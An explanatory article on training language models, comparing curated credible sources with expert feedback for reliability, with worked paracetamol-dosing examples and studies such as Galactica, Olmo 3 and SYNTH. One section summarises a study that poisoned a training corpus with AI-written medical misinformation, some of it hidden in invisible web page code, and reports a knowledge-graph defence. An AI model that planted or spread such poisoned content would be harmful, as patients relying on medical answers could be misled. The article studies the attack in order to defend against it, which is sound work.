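# Credible sources and expert feedback in training AI models: what each contributes to reliability

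## How is a language model trained, and where do sources and experts come in?

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which developers build in two broad steps. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of writing. In post-training, developers show it examples of good answers and score the answers it produces, until it behaves like an assistant.

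Developers can try to make a model more reliable at either step. They can favour credible sources when they choose the training text. These are texts whose claims have passed some check, such as peer-reviewed papers, textbooks, encyclopedias and official guidelines. They can also have experts, people qualified in the field a question belongs to, write example answers and judge what the model produces. Credible sources may not be enough on their own, and expert feedback may not always be worth its cost.

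A doctor might ask a chatbot how much paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) an adult with cirrhosis, an advanced scarring of the liver, can take in a day. Plenty of text is relevant to this question, and a wrong answer could hurt someone.

### Predicting the next token

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it outputs a probability for each token that could come next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". To generate text, the program picks a token, adds it to the end, and repeats. The model answers questions the same way. After a prompt such as "Q: Who wrote the book 'The Origin of Species'? A:" the most likely next token is "Charles", and after that "Darwin".

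In training, the text supplies its own answer key. At each position the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. The pretraining loss adds these penalties up over a text of T tokens:

L = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), for t = 1 to T

Here xₜ is the token at position t. If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, the loss at that position is 0.69; if it gave 0.01, the loss is 4.6. An optimiser then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. After each prediction, the training program discards the model's guess and continues from the real text, so at this stage the model never has to continue from its own mistakes.

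Source text shows what people write, but the loss has no term for whether a statement is true. It penalizes prediction errors the same way in true and false sentences.

Restricting the training text to credible sources has limited benefit because credible sources disagree, for example about paracetamol doses in liver disease. Deng and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Chronic Pain in Patients with Cirrhosis*, report that clinicians generally recommend up to 2 g a day, although small studies found short-term doses of up to 2–4 g tolerable. In *Improving Antiemetic and Analgesic Prescribing Practices for Patients With Advanced Liver Disease*, a 2025 audit, clinicians set out to reduce prescriptions of more than 3 g in 24 hours. In *A Primer on Detecting Cirrhosis and Caring for These Patients* (2011), a physician describes telling patients for two decades that 4 g is acceptable, and adds that no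 data support a 2 g maximum.

Suppose 50% of the relevant sentences in a training set give 2 g, 30% give 3 g and 20% give 4 g. The loss is lowest when the model assigns those figures probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, matching their shares of the training sentences. If the program then picks tokens in proportion to their probability, the model recommends 4 g 20% of the time, in the same tone as it recommends 2 g.

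Developers call the model at this point a base model. It continues documents, so it may not recommend anything when asked a question. University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) reports that the base version of Ministral 3, a small model from the French company Mistral AI, responded to the prompt "List three causes of World War I." with a page from a homework-help website, complete with user numbers and timestamps. Asked about paracetamol, a base model might give a dose, but it might just as easily write the next question of a pharmacology quiz.

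### Choosing the text

The leading companies don't fully disclose what their models are trained on, but the Allen Institute for AI released its Olmo 3 models in 2025 with all their training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists 5.93 trillion tokens for the main pretraining run. Web pages supply 76.1% of them, PDFs from a crawl focused on academic sites supply 13.6%, and Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supply 0.04%. The last share is small partly because encyclopedia text is scarce. Before selection, the team had 3.69 billion tokens of it, compared with 8.14 trillion tokens of web pages.

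Because so much of the training data is web text, developers filter it, usually with a small program that scores each document for quality. Jurafsky and Martin note that developers often build these filters to favour text resembling Wikipedia or books. Olmo 3's developers took their examples of good text from chatbot conversations, instruction data, and a collection of Reddit answers that explain things in simple terms. This is a sensible way to find clear, helpful prose, but it doesn't check facts, so a clearly written page that gives the wrong dose of a medicine could score very well.

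Developers select data more strictly near the end of pretraining, in a phase they call midtraining. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes this phase as widespread among state-of-the-art systems. According to *ReMiT* (2026), the mixture shifts towards higher-quality text, with more science, code and reasoning, while the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, falls quickly. Small but valuable sources can make a difference in this phase, and Ettinger and colleagues reserve them for it.

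The midtraining run for the smaller Olmo 3 model used 100 billion tokens, under 2% of the number in the main run, but the model's average score on mathematics tests rose from 23.5 to 59.8. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, rose from 62.3 to 66.9. These gains should not be credited to credible sources, because more than half of the midtraining text was synthetic, much of it practice problems, question-and-answer pairs and worked reasoning written by other models. Web pages and academic PDFs made up about a third. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) also lists instruction-formatted data as a typical ingredient of midtraining. Midtraining therefore already mixes learning from sources with learning from examples of good answers.

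### Showing and judging

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect demonstrations, each a question with an answer for the model to imitate, and continue training with the same kind of loss as before. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes the objective at this stage as the probability of the answer's tokens given the question.

For the paracetamol question, a liver specialist might write a demonstration that gives 2 g a day as the usual limit, explains that the evidence is thin, and asks whether the patient drinks, has acute viral hepatitis or is critically ill, since Deng and Rubin advise caution in these cases. Training on this answer makes each of its tokens more probable after such a question. The model becomes unlikely to continue with the quiz or the homework page, and more likely to ask about alcohol. A demonstration therefore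 shows the model how to respond to this particular question, which the literature mostly doesn't cover. Whether it can also add knowledge that the model lacked is disputed. But it gives no information about answers the specialist didn't write, so if the model still leans towards 4 g on a differently worded question, this stage doesn't penalise that error.

Preference ratings help correct the model's own errors. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a rater marks which is better. Suppose one answer calls 4 g safe for everybody with cirrhosis, and the other gives 2 g and asks about alcohol. If a specialist picks the second, training on that choice makes similar answers more likely and answers like the first less likely. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that developers can either train a separate reward model to predict such judgements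 or update the language model directly on the pairs.

The rating is only as reliable as the rater. Someone without medical training might prefer the more confident answer, and the physician who wrote the 2011 primer would presumably accept an answer of 4 g.

Reinforcement learning scores single answers instead of using pairs. The model tries a question many times, each attempt gets a score, and training shifts the model towards the higher-scoring attempts. *Controllable AI* (2026) says this stage differs from the earlier ones in that developers optimise the model over its own outputs. The score can come from a reward model or from a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for a good answer to one question. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each rubric criterion in HealthBench, a medical test from OpenAI, carries positive or negative points. A paracetamol rubric could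 award points for stating the 2 g limit and asking about alcohol, and subtract points for suggesting ibuprofen, which Deng and Rubin would generally avoid in cirrhosis.

The number can also come from an automatic check. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a program compares mathematical answers with known solutions and runs the model's code against test cases. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) also uses automatic checks, because every training question could be checked unambiguously. This avoided the need for a reward model, whose errors might overwhelm the training signal. Medical answers are harder to check this way. A program could look for "2 g" in an answer, but it would pass a reply that gives the figure and never mentions alcohol.

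*What Broke & Why* (2026) states that reinforcement learning cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes. This limit applies to all scoring. If the model doesn't ask about alcohol in any of its answers, a specialist cannot reward it for asking.

Training does not require a human expert at every step, and for Olmo 3, other language models did most of the work that experts might have done. They wrote nearly all of the roughly 2.25 million demonstrations for its larger reasoning model. No rater judged the 200,000 preference pairs. Ettinger and colleagues instead paired an answer from a strong model with one from a much weaker model, and assumed the strong model's answer was better. Further imitation of the strong model's answers made Olmo 3 worse, while training on the contrast between strong and weak answers improved it, which suggests that comparisons carry information that good examples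 alone do not.

The last stage used about 100,000 prompts, with automatic checks for some and a language model as judge for others. The score on a test of following exact instructions, which a program can verify, rose from 37.0 after fine-tuning to 68.1 at the end of an extended run. The score on PopQA, a test of factual recall, rose from 33.1 to 37.0 after the preference stage and then fell to 30.9. Training improved the skills that the checks measured, and the checks did not focus on factual recall.

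### The parts of reliability

A reliable model gives correct answers, indicates when an answer is uncertain, and gives the same answer when someone rewords the question. These are separate abilities, so it is useful to measure each one on its own.

| Part | How to measure it | In the paracetamol case |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Compare answers with a reference | The model gives the accepted limit |
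| Calibration | Compare stated confidence with the share of right answers | Of the doses it gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right |
| Abstention | Count refusals, and check whether an answer would have been wrong | It declines to name a dose for a critically ill patient |
| Consistency under rewording | Ask the same thing in other words | "Acetaminophen" and "paracetamol" lead to the same figure |
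| Fidelity to a cited source | Check that the source exists and supports the claim | It doesn't attribute a 4 g recommendation to Deng and Rubin |
| Practical judgement | Have experts score whole answers to realistic cases | It asks about alcohol first |

Some of these have standard formulas. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure calibration by sorting answers into bins by stated confidence. In each bin b they take the gap between the average confidence c_b and the share of successes y_b, weight it by the bin's share of all N answers, and subtract the total from 1:

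Calibration = 1 − Σ_b (n_b / N) · |y_b − c_b|

A perfect score is 1. For rewording, they divide accuracy on paraphrased prompts by accuracy on the originals and cap the result at 1. This measure is fairly lenient, because a model can fail on different questions after each rewording without lowering its score, as long as its average accuracy stays the same. Even so, across 15 models and two sets of tasks, they found that large recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

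Practical judgement is hard to reduce to formulas, and here even measuring it depends on experts. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes HealthBench Professional as a set of 525 cases built around clinicians' questions, each with a rubric that physicians developed.

*User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) shows that a chatbot can do well on one measure of reliability and poorly on another. Between July and September 2025, the researchers asked six freely available chatbots to dose antibiotics for three hypothetical patients with failing kidneys. OpenEvidence, a medical chatbot, agreed with the research literature 94% of the time and acknowledged uncertainty in half its answers. Claude acknowledged uncertainty every time and agreed with the literature 69% of the time, but it seldom gave the same dose when an investigator repeated a prompt. ChatGPT cited only real articles, but it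 agreed with the literature half the time and never acknowledged uncertainty.

Three cases are not many, and newer models have since replaced these, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems. The more lasting lesson is that a model's measured accuracy can depend a good deal on which credible source its answers are checked against. When Hambrick and colleagues replaced the literature with Lexicomp, a drug reference that hospitals commonly use, Claude's agreement dropped from 69% to 28%.

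### Two positions

On one view, carefully chosen text is enough to make a model reliable. Experts have written down much of what they know, so if the model has read the right textbooks, post-training only needs to teach it how to respond. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) calls training data a major determinant of performance, and building the base model took over 90% of the computing power used to train Olmo 3. Supporters of this view could also point to OpenEvidence, which Hambrick and colleagues describe as trained on medical literature and which did much better than the general chatbots. But OpenEvidence also cited sources in every answer, so its lead may owe as much to looking things up as to training.

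The word "quality" can also be misleading. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* defines an example as high quality if spending training effort on it improves the target objective. By that standard, a synthetic quiz can be higher quality than a textbook, so the plentiful evidence that high-quality data help doesn't necessarily show that credible sources do.

The other view is that experts have to teach the model. Much of what a good doctor does with the paracetamol question, such as asking about alcohol or declining to name a figure, is seldom written down next to the question. Reading also doesn't expose a model's own mistakes, so its answers have to be checked. These points seem right, but they only partly support using experts. Experts are expensive and disagree with one another, so a doctor who says 2 g and one who says 4 g would reward opposite answers. For some questions, a program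 can check the answers instead of a person.

Developers use both credible sources and expert feedback, as the Olmo 3 team did, so the disagreement is about what would be lost without one of them. If well-chosen text is enough, a model trained only on credible sources should already get most of its facts right, and later training should change little besides the form of its answers. But if experts are indispensable, that model should keep making mistakes that better sources would not fix.

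## What happened when models were trained mainly on credible sources?

One way to find out whether good text is enough is to train a model on little else and see what it gets wrong. In *Galactica*, a small team at Meta (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) came close to doing this. They asked whether a working language model could be trained on a curated corpus, where the developers choose the sources and know what went in. Most developers at the time used as much of the web as they could.

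Galactica's corpus had 106 billion tokens. Apart from 0.2% of miscellaneous text, it broke down as follows.

| Source | Share of tokens | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 83.0% | 48 million papers and abstracts |
| Code | 6.9% | Academic software |
| Reference material | 6.5% | Wikipedia, textbooks, lecture notes, science questions from Stack Exchange |
| Knowledge bases | 2.0% | Records of chemical compounds, proteins and the like |
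| Filtered web text | 1.0% | Pages from a general web crawl |
| Task prompts | 0.3% | Exercises with answers, such as exam questions and summaries |

This corpus was scholarly, but less strictly checked than "48 million papers" suggests. About 40 million of those were only abstracts. Some 40% of the paper tokens came from arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review. Stack Exchange, where anyone can answer a question, supplied about as many tokens as the filtered web pages.

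The task prompts also matter, though they were a tiny share of the training data. They resemble the demonstrations that developers normally save for post-training. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate the effects of the prompts and the papers, so even Galactica doesn't show the effect of source text alone.

### What the corpus improved

The largest Galactica model, with 120 billion parameters, did well for its time on tests of scientific knowledge. The team gave it the names of 434 well-known equations and asked for the formulas in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics. It got 68.2% right, compared with 49.0% for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 8.9% for OPT-175B, a general model from Meta. It also did better than GPT-3 at predicting the products of chemical reactions (43.1% against 35.1%).

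Galactica's advantage didn't extend to everything. On a set of biomedical facts, it scored 8.0% and GPT-3 scored 8.4%. On high-school biology, it scored 69.4%, while Chinchilla, a general model from DeepMind, scored 80.3%. Taylor and colleagues suspected that Galactica's corpus, which was mostly research papers, had too little elementary material.

Galactica was also less toxic. When the researchers gave several models the openings of sentences, some of them offensive, Galactica continued them with abuse much less often than the others. Given pairs of sentences that differed in how stereotyped they were, it preferred the more stereotyped one 60.5% of the time, compared with 67.2% for GPT-3, 69.5% for OPT and 50% for an unbiased model. This isn't surprising, since Meta had trained OPT partly on Reddit posts, which gave it more abuse to imitate.

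### Does better text make a model more truthful?

If a model gives false answers because its training text contains false claims, removing most of the unreliable text should help a great deal. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests models with 817 questions in 38 categories, designed to elicit "imitative falsehoods", which are false answers that a model finds likely because they are common in its training text. For example, GPT-3 answered that people who crack their knuckles a lot may develop arthritis. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 answered that you would have seven years of bad luck, while the smallest gave a true but unhelpful statement about glass.

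Larger models were generally less truthful, as expected if they were better at learning what people write. The best model gave truthful answers 58% of the time, and a person with internet access managed 94%. Lin and colleagues count "No comment" as truthful, so they also scored whether answers were informative. To produce just over half the questions, they wrote candidates and removed any that GPT-3 consistently got right. The test focuses on questions that models are likely to get wrong, so its scores don't measure how often a model is wrong across all questions.

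Galactica scored 26% on a multiple-choice version of the test, in which each question had one correct answer and four or five false ones. OPT-175B scored 21%, and guessing would get roughly 20%. Taylor and colleagues concluded that "data alone does not cause language models to struggle at this task". They reasoned that if bad web text were the whole problem, a model trained on hardly any of it should have beaten OPT-175B by far more than five points.

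This reading is reasonable, but the score doesn't prove it. Few research papers discuss broken mirrors, so Galactica may have lacked the everyday knowledge that the test requires. Credible sources also contain myths, because an encyclopedia has to describe a superstition to reject it. Galactica's score also rose with size, from 19% for the smallest model to 26% for the largest, whereas Lin and colleagues had found that scores fell with size in models trained on web text, so curation may have helped a little.

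Later results make post-training look more important. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, an early 2025 update to the test, reports that larger models no longer do worse and that the strongest model tried, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human performance. It also reports that base models score substantially below chat models with similar results on general capability tests, and concludes from this that post-training makes models more truthful. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, since chat models differ from base models in many ways, but the gap is hard to explain by source text alone.

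The newer high scores should be treated with some caution because the test's answer choices contain clues to which one is correct. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the old multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The test's creators then released a version with two choices per question, and found little sign that models had been exploiting the flaw. But *Judging by the Cover* reports that surface clues remain in the new version, and removes the pairs that give the answer away, leaving only 476 of 790. Such clues don't explain Galactica's low score, since they would raise a score rather than lower it.

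### Three days in public

Meta opened a public demo of Galactica in November 2022 and took it down after three days. According to Computing's *Meta pulls Galactica language model three days after launch*, Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, found its answers wrong or biased in every case he tried. He said they still sounded authoritative. The biologist Carl Bergstrom also reported incorrect results. Meta's content filter blocked requests for text about racism or AIDS.

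Researchers writing in The Conversation asked the demo to explain ideas from their own fields. It used the right buzzwords but got the details wrong, for instance by mixing up related algorithms. Papers about two similar algorithms share most of their vocabulary, so a model can switch from one algorithm to the other while every sentence still looks probable. The resulting explanation would be false even if every paper were correct.

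The same researchers point out that scientific papers lean towards certainty and positive results. A model that imitates them will tend to sound confident whether or not it is right. Scholarly text may be worse in this respect than a web forum, where people say "I think" and "not sure".

The demo also invented citations. Ross Taylor, Galactica's lead author, gave Lambert a partial explanation in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*. The team had raised the demo's temperature, which makes the model choose less probable tokens more often. This improved the prose but made the citations less accurate. But the citations weren't dependable in the paper's own tests either. When the researchers cut a passage off just before a reference, the largest model named the right paper 36.6% of the time. Some of the other papers it named may also have been suitable,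 and it beat the search tools that the team compared it with.

### How much does Galactica prove?

The public reaction to Galactica is weak evidence about its accuracy, because critics posted the worst answers they could get and nobody compared its error rate with that of a similar model. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, said in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) that Galactica hallucinated less than other models, although the article gives no figures. ChatGPT, which appeared two weeks after Galactica was withdrawn, also hallucinated but became enormously popular.

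Galactica also had several handicaps unrelated to curation. Willison (2023) quotes Taylor as saying that the team of eight released "a base model without checks", partly to learn what scientists would ask and use those queries in later post-training. The model had no supervised fine-tuning and couldn't look anything up. The only papers in its corpus were open-access, and Taylor and colleagues expected considerably better performance with paywalled ones. The corpus was also tiny by current standards, since the main run for Olmo 3 used about 56 times as many tokens as it contained.

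So the case shows that curation was insufficient for this model, but not that a larger and better collection would fail. There is another reason to think that text wasn't the only thing missing, though. In Lambert's interview, Taylor recalls that Galactica solved about 48% of the problems in GSM8k, a set of school mathematics questions, on a single try. When it had 100 tries at each problem, it got at least one right answer for 98% of them. Taylor concluded that the model had the knowledge but wasn't reliable. The 98% overstates the model's ability, because a hundred tries leave room for lucky answers and the training text included GSM8k's practice problems. But a gap that wide still suggests that more papers were not what the model needed most, at least for this kind of question.

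### Adding credible text to a general model

Galactica had no otherwise identical model trained on ordinary web text to compare it with, so it is hard to say how much its corpus helped. A cleaner method is to continue pretraining an existing model on credible text and compare the result with the original. Developers have done this many times in medicine.

Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, compared seven medical language models with the general models they were built from. The medical models had been further trained on text that included articles from PubMed, the main index of medical research, and clinical guidelines from bodies such as the World Health Organization. The researchers tested the models on questions from medical licensing exams and similar sources. They searched for the best prompt for each model separately,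 because a prompt that suits one model can put another at a disadvantage, and they counted one model as better only when the difference was statistically significant.

With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models won 12.1% of the comparisons, tied 49.8% and lost 38.2%, so the extra medical text hurt about three times as often as it helped. Only BioMistral-7B improved consistently, and it started from a fairly weak general model.

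*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) extended the study to ten medical models and to questions about real clinical notes. On the clinical-note questions, the medical models won 26.7% of the comparisons and lost 56.7%. Clinical notes are full of jargon and grammatical errors and don't look much like journal articles, so training on articles may be poor preparation for them. After the researchers fine-tuned both models in each pair on practice questions, the medical models led by an average of 1.6% on exam-style questions and had no significant lead on clinical notes.

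These results are some of the strongest evidence against relying on credible text, but the general models had probably already trained on a good deal of medical literature, perhaps including the same articles. The studies therefore test the value of extra medical text, and medical text as a whole could still be indispensable. Multiple-choice exams also don't show whether a model invents facts when it writes freely.

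Text that a model hasn't already seen might help more, and company filings are a good candidate. BeanCounter, a dataset described in Chicago Booth's *Specialized Data Could Improve AI*, holds 159 billion tokens of reports that companies must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Less than 0.1% of its text appears in datasets drawn from the main public web crawl. *BeanCounter* (2024) argues that the filings are credible because companies face civil and criminal penalties for false statements, which is arguably a stronger incentive for accuracy than peer review provides.

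The researchers continued pretraining two small general models on these filings. As with Galactica, toxic output fell and performance in the subject improved. The drop in toxic output was 18–33%, and the improvement was up to about 4% on two finance tasks. One task was to pick out names, places and dates, and the other was to judge whether a sentence of financial news was good or bad for a share price. Neither task required the models to state a fact, so the experiment didn't test whether legally vetted text makes a model more truthful.

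### Training only on chosen text

Since 2025, researchers have returned to training models entirely on chosen text. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, and shows that developers can train capable models on it. This is important for copyright, but an open licence only covers who may copy a text, so the text may still be false.

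*It's All Training* (2026) describes a more relevant experiment, in which language models used 58,698 Wikipedia articles to write SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens. One model wrote questions about each passage, and another, given the passage, wrote answers and the reasoning that leads to them. The researchers then trained new models on SYNTH, ranging from 56 million to 13 billion parameters, without separate fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

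This result favors source text less than it seems to, because much of the content of post-training has moved into the corpus, even though the separate stage is gone. The text consists largely of questions and answers, and 20% of the questions that test knowledge call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge. The researchers added these because a model trained only on confident answers learns to answer everything. The models that wrote the corpus were trained on answers from a much stronger model.

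The researchers also trained an identical 600-million-parameter model on plain English Wikipedia. It produced no valid answers to multiple-choice questions until they fine-tuned it on about 140,000 conversations and exam questions. Even then, it trailed the SYNTH model by at least 16 points on multiple-choice tests. SYNTH also contains arithmetic and other exercises, so its form can't explain the whole gap. Still, the Wikipedia model's poor results suggest that credible text alone isn't enough.

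The best evidence on reliability comes from a test of factual precision. The researchers asked each model what it knew about 500 topics from its own training articles. A language model split the replies into single claims and compared them with the article. With S for the share of claims that the article supports and C for the share that it contradicts,

precision = S / (S + C)

The article that the training text came from supported 46.0% of the largest model's claims (S) and contradicted 10.3% (C), which gives a precision of 81.7%. The 600-million-parameter model reached 79.3%. These are good scores for such small models, but about one checkable claim in five contradicted the article. This fits with a proof that models trained on error-free text still make errors.

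On 600 topics outside the training articles, the largest SYNTH model declined to answer 67% of the time, compared with 20% on familiar topics. OLMoE, a web-trained model with a similar number of active parameters, declined only 7% of the time. However, when the SYNTH model did answer about unfamiliar topics, its precision fell to 62%, compared with 81% for OLMoE, presumably because the web had covered more of those topics than SYNTH's small, clean corpus.

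The researchers then removed the written reasoning from SYNTH and left the questions and answers unchanged. Factual recall dropped by only 0.5 points on average, but the score on TruthfulQA fell by 9.1 points, which is more than Galactica's lead over OPT. Truthfulness therefore depended a good deal on whether the training text showed how to reach an answer, even when the articles and answers were the same.

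Published text often leaves out steps of reasoning, and the developers of two models thought they had to add them even though they trusted their sources. Taylor and colleagues had noticed that people write down the main steps of an argument and do the rest in their heads, so they added worked solutions to Galactica's corpus. *LegalOne* (2026) likewise describes the logic in legal scholarship as often implicit or fragmented. Its developers had a language model turn papers, commentaries and textbooks into explicit chains of reasoning for midtraining.

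### The publishers' case for trusted content

Scholarly publishers argue that an AI tool's trustworthiness depends on the content behind it. In *Misinformation at machine speed*, the publisher Elsevier says that anyone can contribute to the open internet, whereas peer review, editorial standards and retractions protect the scholarly record. It adds that good tools need full articles as well as abstracts, and regular updates so that they don't repeat retracted findings.

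Elsevier has a commercial interest in this conclusion. It sells access to journals and AI tools built on them, so it gains if universities decide that freely available text isn't good enough. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and Galactica did lack paywalled papers, while most of its training documents were abstracts. A model can also keep repeating a finding long after the journal has retracted it.

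But the article reports no experiment in which a model trained on peer-reviewed text makes fewer errors than one trained on other text. It also conflates training a model on content with looking content up when someone asks a question. Some of its advice is about lookup tools, which can help even if the model's training text was ordinary. Elsevier concedes that trustworthy content is "only part of the equation".

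Elsevier warns that AI tools fabricate citations, and quotes a researcher who became wary of the tools for this reason. This is one of its main examples, but it counts against the emphasis on content, because a model usually assembles a fabricated citation from plausible names and titles rather than copying it from an unreliable website. Galactica did this after training on millions of genuine papers.

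## What does better source text improve, and can a model learn which sources to believe?

Galactica's developers picked most of their sources themselves. Choosing sources individually doesn't work for a model that needs trillions of tokens, so most developers start from the web and discard the pages that look worst. How much they gain depends on what the filter looks for and how much harm the remaining bad text does. They would need less filtering if the model learned which sources to discount, and there is some evidence that it can.

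### Filtering web pages

For example, the developers of FineWeb-Edu, an English web corpus from 2024, filtered web pages by how educational they were. As Fan, Hashemi and colleagues explain in *Beyond URLs* (2025), a language model first rated 410,000 pages from 0 (not educational) to 5 (highly educational). The developers then fitted a small statistical model to predict this rating from a page's text, which takes far less computation than rating every page with the language model. They kept the pages that scored at least 3 after rounding.

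No expert rated these pages and, as with the filter for Olmo 3, the score doesn't measure whether a page is true.

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on each of three web corpora, using 160 billion tokens each time, and averaged its scores on ten tests, mostly of knowledge and common sense. The model did best with DCLM, worse with RefinedWeb and worst with C4. DCLM consists of RefinedWeb pages that a quality classifier selected, so its higher score than RefinedWeb is good evidence that filtering helps.

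Filtering a second time added little. When Gao and colleagues ran the classifier over DCLM again and kept the top 70% of documents, the average score rose from 55.7 to 56.0. Training on 80 billion more tokens of ordinary DCLM text raised it to 56.7. The score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 35.2 to 37.8 in both cases, so cleaner text improved truthfulness no more than extra text did. These were single training runs with at most 1,000 questions per test, so differences of two or three points could be partly due to chance.

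### One token in 100,000

Some misinformation gets through any filter, and even a small amount may do damage. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber and colleagues simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular public training corpus, by adding AI-written medical misinformation. According to NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works, corrupting 0.001% of the training data, or one token in every 100,000, was enough to raise the risk of medical harm significantly. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, put the increase in harmful answers at 4.8%, a modest rise but a large one for so little corrupted data.

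One of the team's examples was a fabricated study on the safety of opening the skull without anaesthesia. The team also showed that an attacker could hide such articles in web page code that visitors don't see, where a program collecting training text might still pick them up. A filter that selects educational or scholarly writing is poorly suited to stopping this, since a competent forger will imitate that style.

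The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the standard medical tests, probably because those tests are multiple-choice and draw questions from all of medicine. A model can learn a false claim about one operation without losing any knowledge the tests cover, and the harm appears only when it writes freely about that operation. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (2026) concludes that test scores can't be the main evidence that a medical model is safe.

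There is far too much training text for doctors to read, though they could presumably spot many of the false articles if they did. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (2026) calls expert screening of whole training sets impractical and prohibitively expensive. The NYU team is instead developing a program that checks the model's answers by comparing medical claims with a knowledge graph, a database of established relations between things such as drugs and diseases. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Its value in a clinic would also depend on how often it flags sound advice.

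### Junk text and the room for facts

Much of the bad text on the web is useless rather than harmful, but it still takes up some of a model's limited capacity to store facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured that capacity in *Physics of Language Models*.

They invented up to 20 million people, drew each one's birth date, university, employer and other details at random, and trained models from scratch on the resulting biographies. The facts follow no pattern, so a model can't guess them and has to store each one. Picking one birth city out of 200 takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, and one person's details take about 48 bits in all. From the model's remaining errors, Allen-Zhu and Li worked out the least number of bits it must have stored, and divided by its size:

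Capacity ratio = bits of knowledge stored / number of parameters

Models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter once each fact had appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit after 100 appearances. At the higher rate, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, which by their estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain together. If that is right, lack of space doesn't explain why much larger models get textbook facts wrong. A likelier reason is that some of those facts appear only a handful of times in training.

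Allen-Zhu and Li then made seven-eighths of the training text junk and measured how many of the useful facts the model still stored. The junk was biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared no more than once. Allen-Zhu and Li compared the result with the number of facts stored by a model that had seen each useful fact 100 times and no junk.

| Other seven-eighths of the text | Appearances of each useful fact | Capacity for useful facts |
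|---|---|---|
| Random junk | 100 | Up to 20 times lower |
| Random junk | 300 | 3 times lower |
| Random junk | 600 | 1.5 times lower |
| Random junk | 1,000 | 1.3 times lower |
| The same 1,000 people, over and over | 100 | Unchanged |
| Random junk, with a marker on the useful text | 100 | 2 times lower |
| Random junk, with a marker on the useful text | 300 | Unchanged |

The junk biographies are as accurate as the useful ones. They are junk only because each fact appears too rarely for the model to learn it. A carefully checked catalogue of real serial numbers would be junk in the same sense. So the experiment is a strong argument for selecting text, but not specifically for selecting credible text.

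The marker in the last two rows was one special token at the start of every useful biography. The training data didn't include an explanation of the token, but adding it recovered most of the lost capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that developers could get the same benefit by starting each web page with its domain name, so that a model could learn on its own that Wikipedia is a useful source. They didn't test this on real pages, but others soon did.

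### Attaching the web address

Gao and colleagues put the domain name in front of each document for the first 90% of pretraining. The model doesn't have to predict the name, but it can use it to predict everything that follows, so the loss becomes

L = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | source, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Suppose one website always gives 2 g as the daily limit for paracetamol in cirrhosis and another always gives 4 g. A model trained on the text without the sites' addresses can only learn how common each figure is, but including the addresses lets it learn which site gives which figure. But if a patient asks about the limit without naming a site, the model may well still give either figure, depending on how common each was in its training text.

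Gao and colleagues left the addresses out for the last 10% of training. This was necessary because a model that had seen addresses throughout training did badly without them, scoring 28.8 on a set of hard science questions, compared with 42.7 for an ordinary model. A model trained with this final phase averaged 56.7 on the ten tests after 160 billion tokens, the same as an ordinary model after 240 billion. Its TruthfulQA score was 38.5, slightly above the longer-trained ordinary model's 37.8.

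Adding a web address to the question also changed the answers. The model got 60.9% of common-sense questions right when they were preceded by the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, and 54.7% with no address. The model had evidently learned something about how the two sites differ, and it could give better answers than it did without an address. But after experiments with scrambled addresses, Gao and colleagues concluded that an address helps in training mainly by grouping documents from the same source. The site's name and reputation don't seem to matter much.

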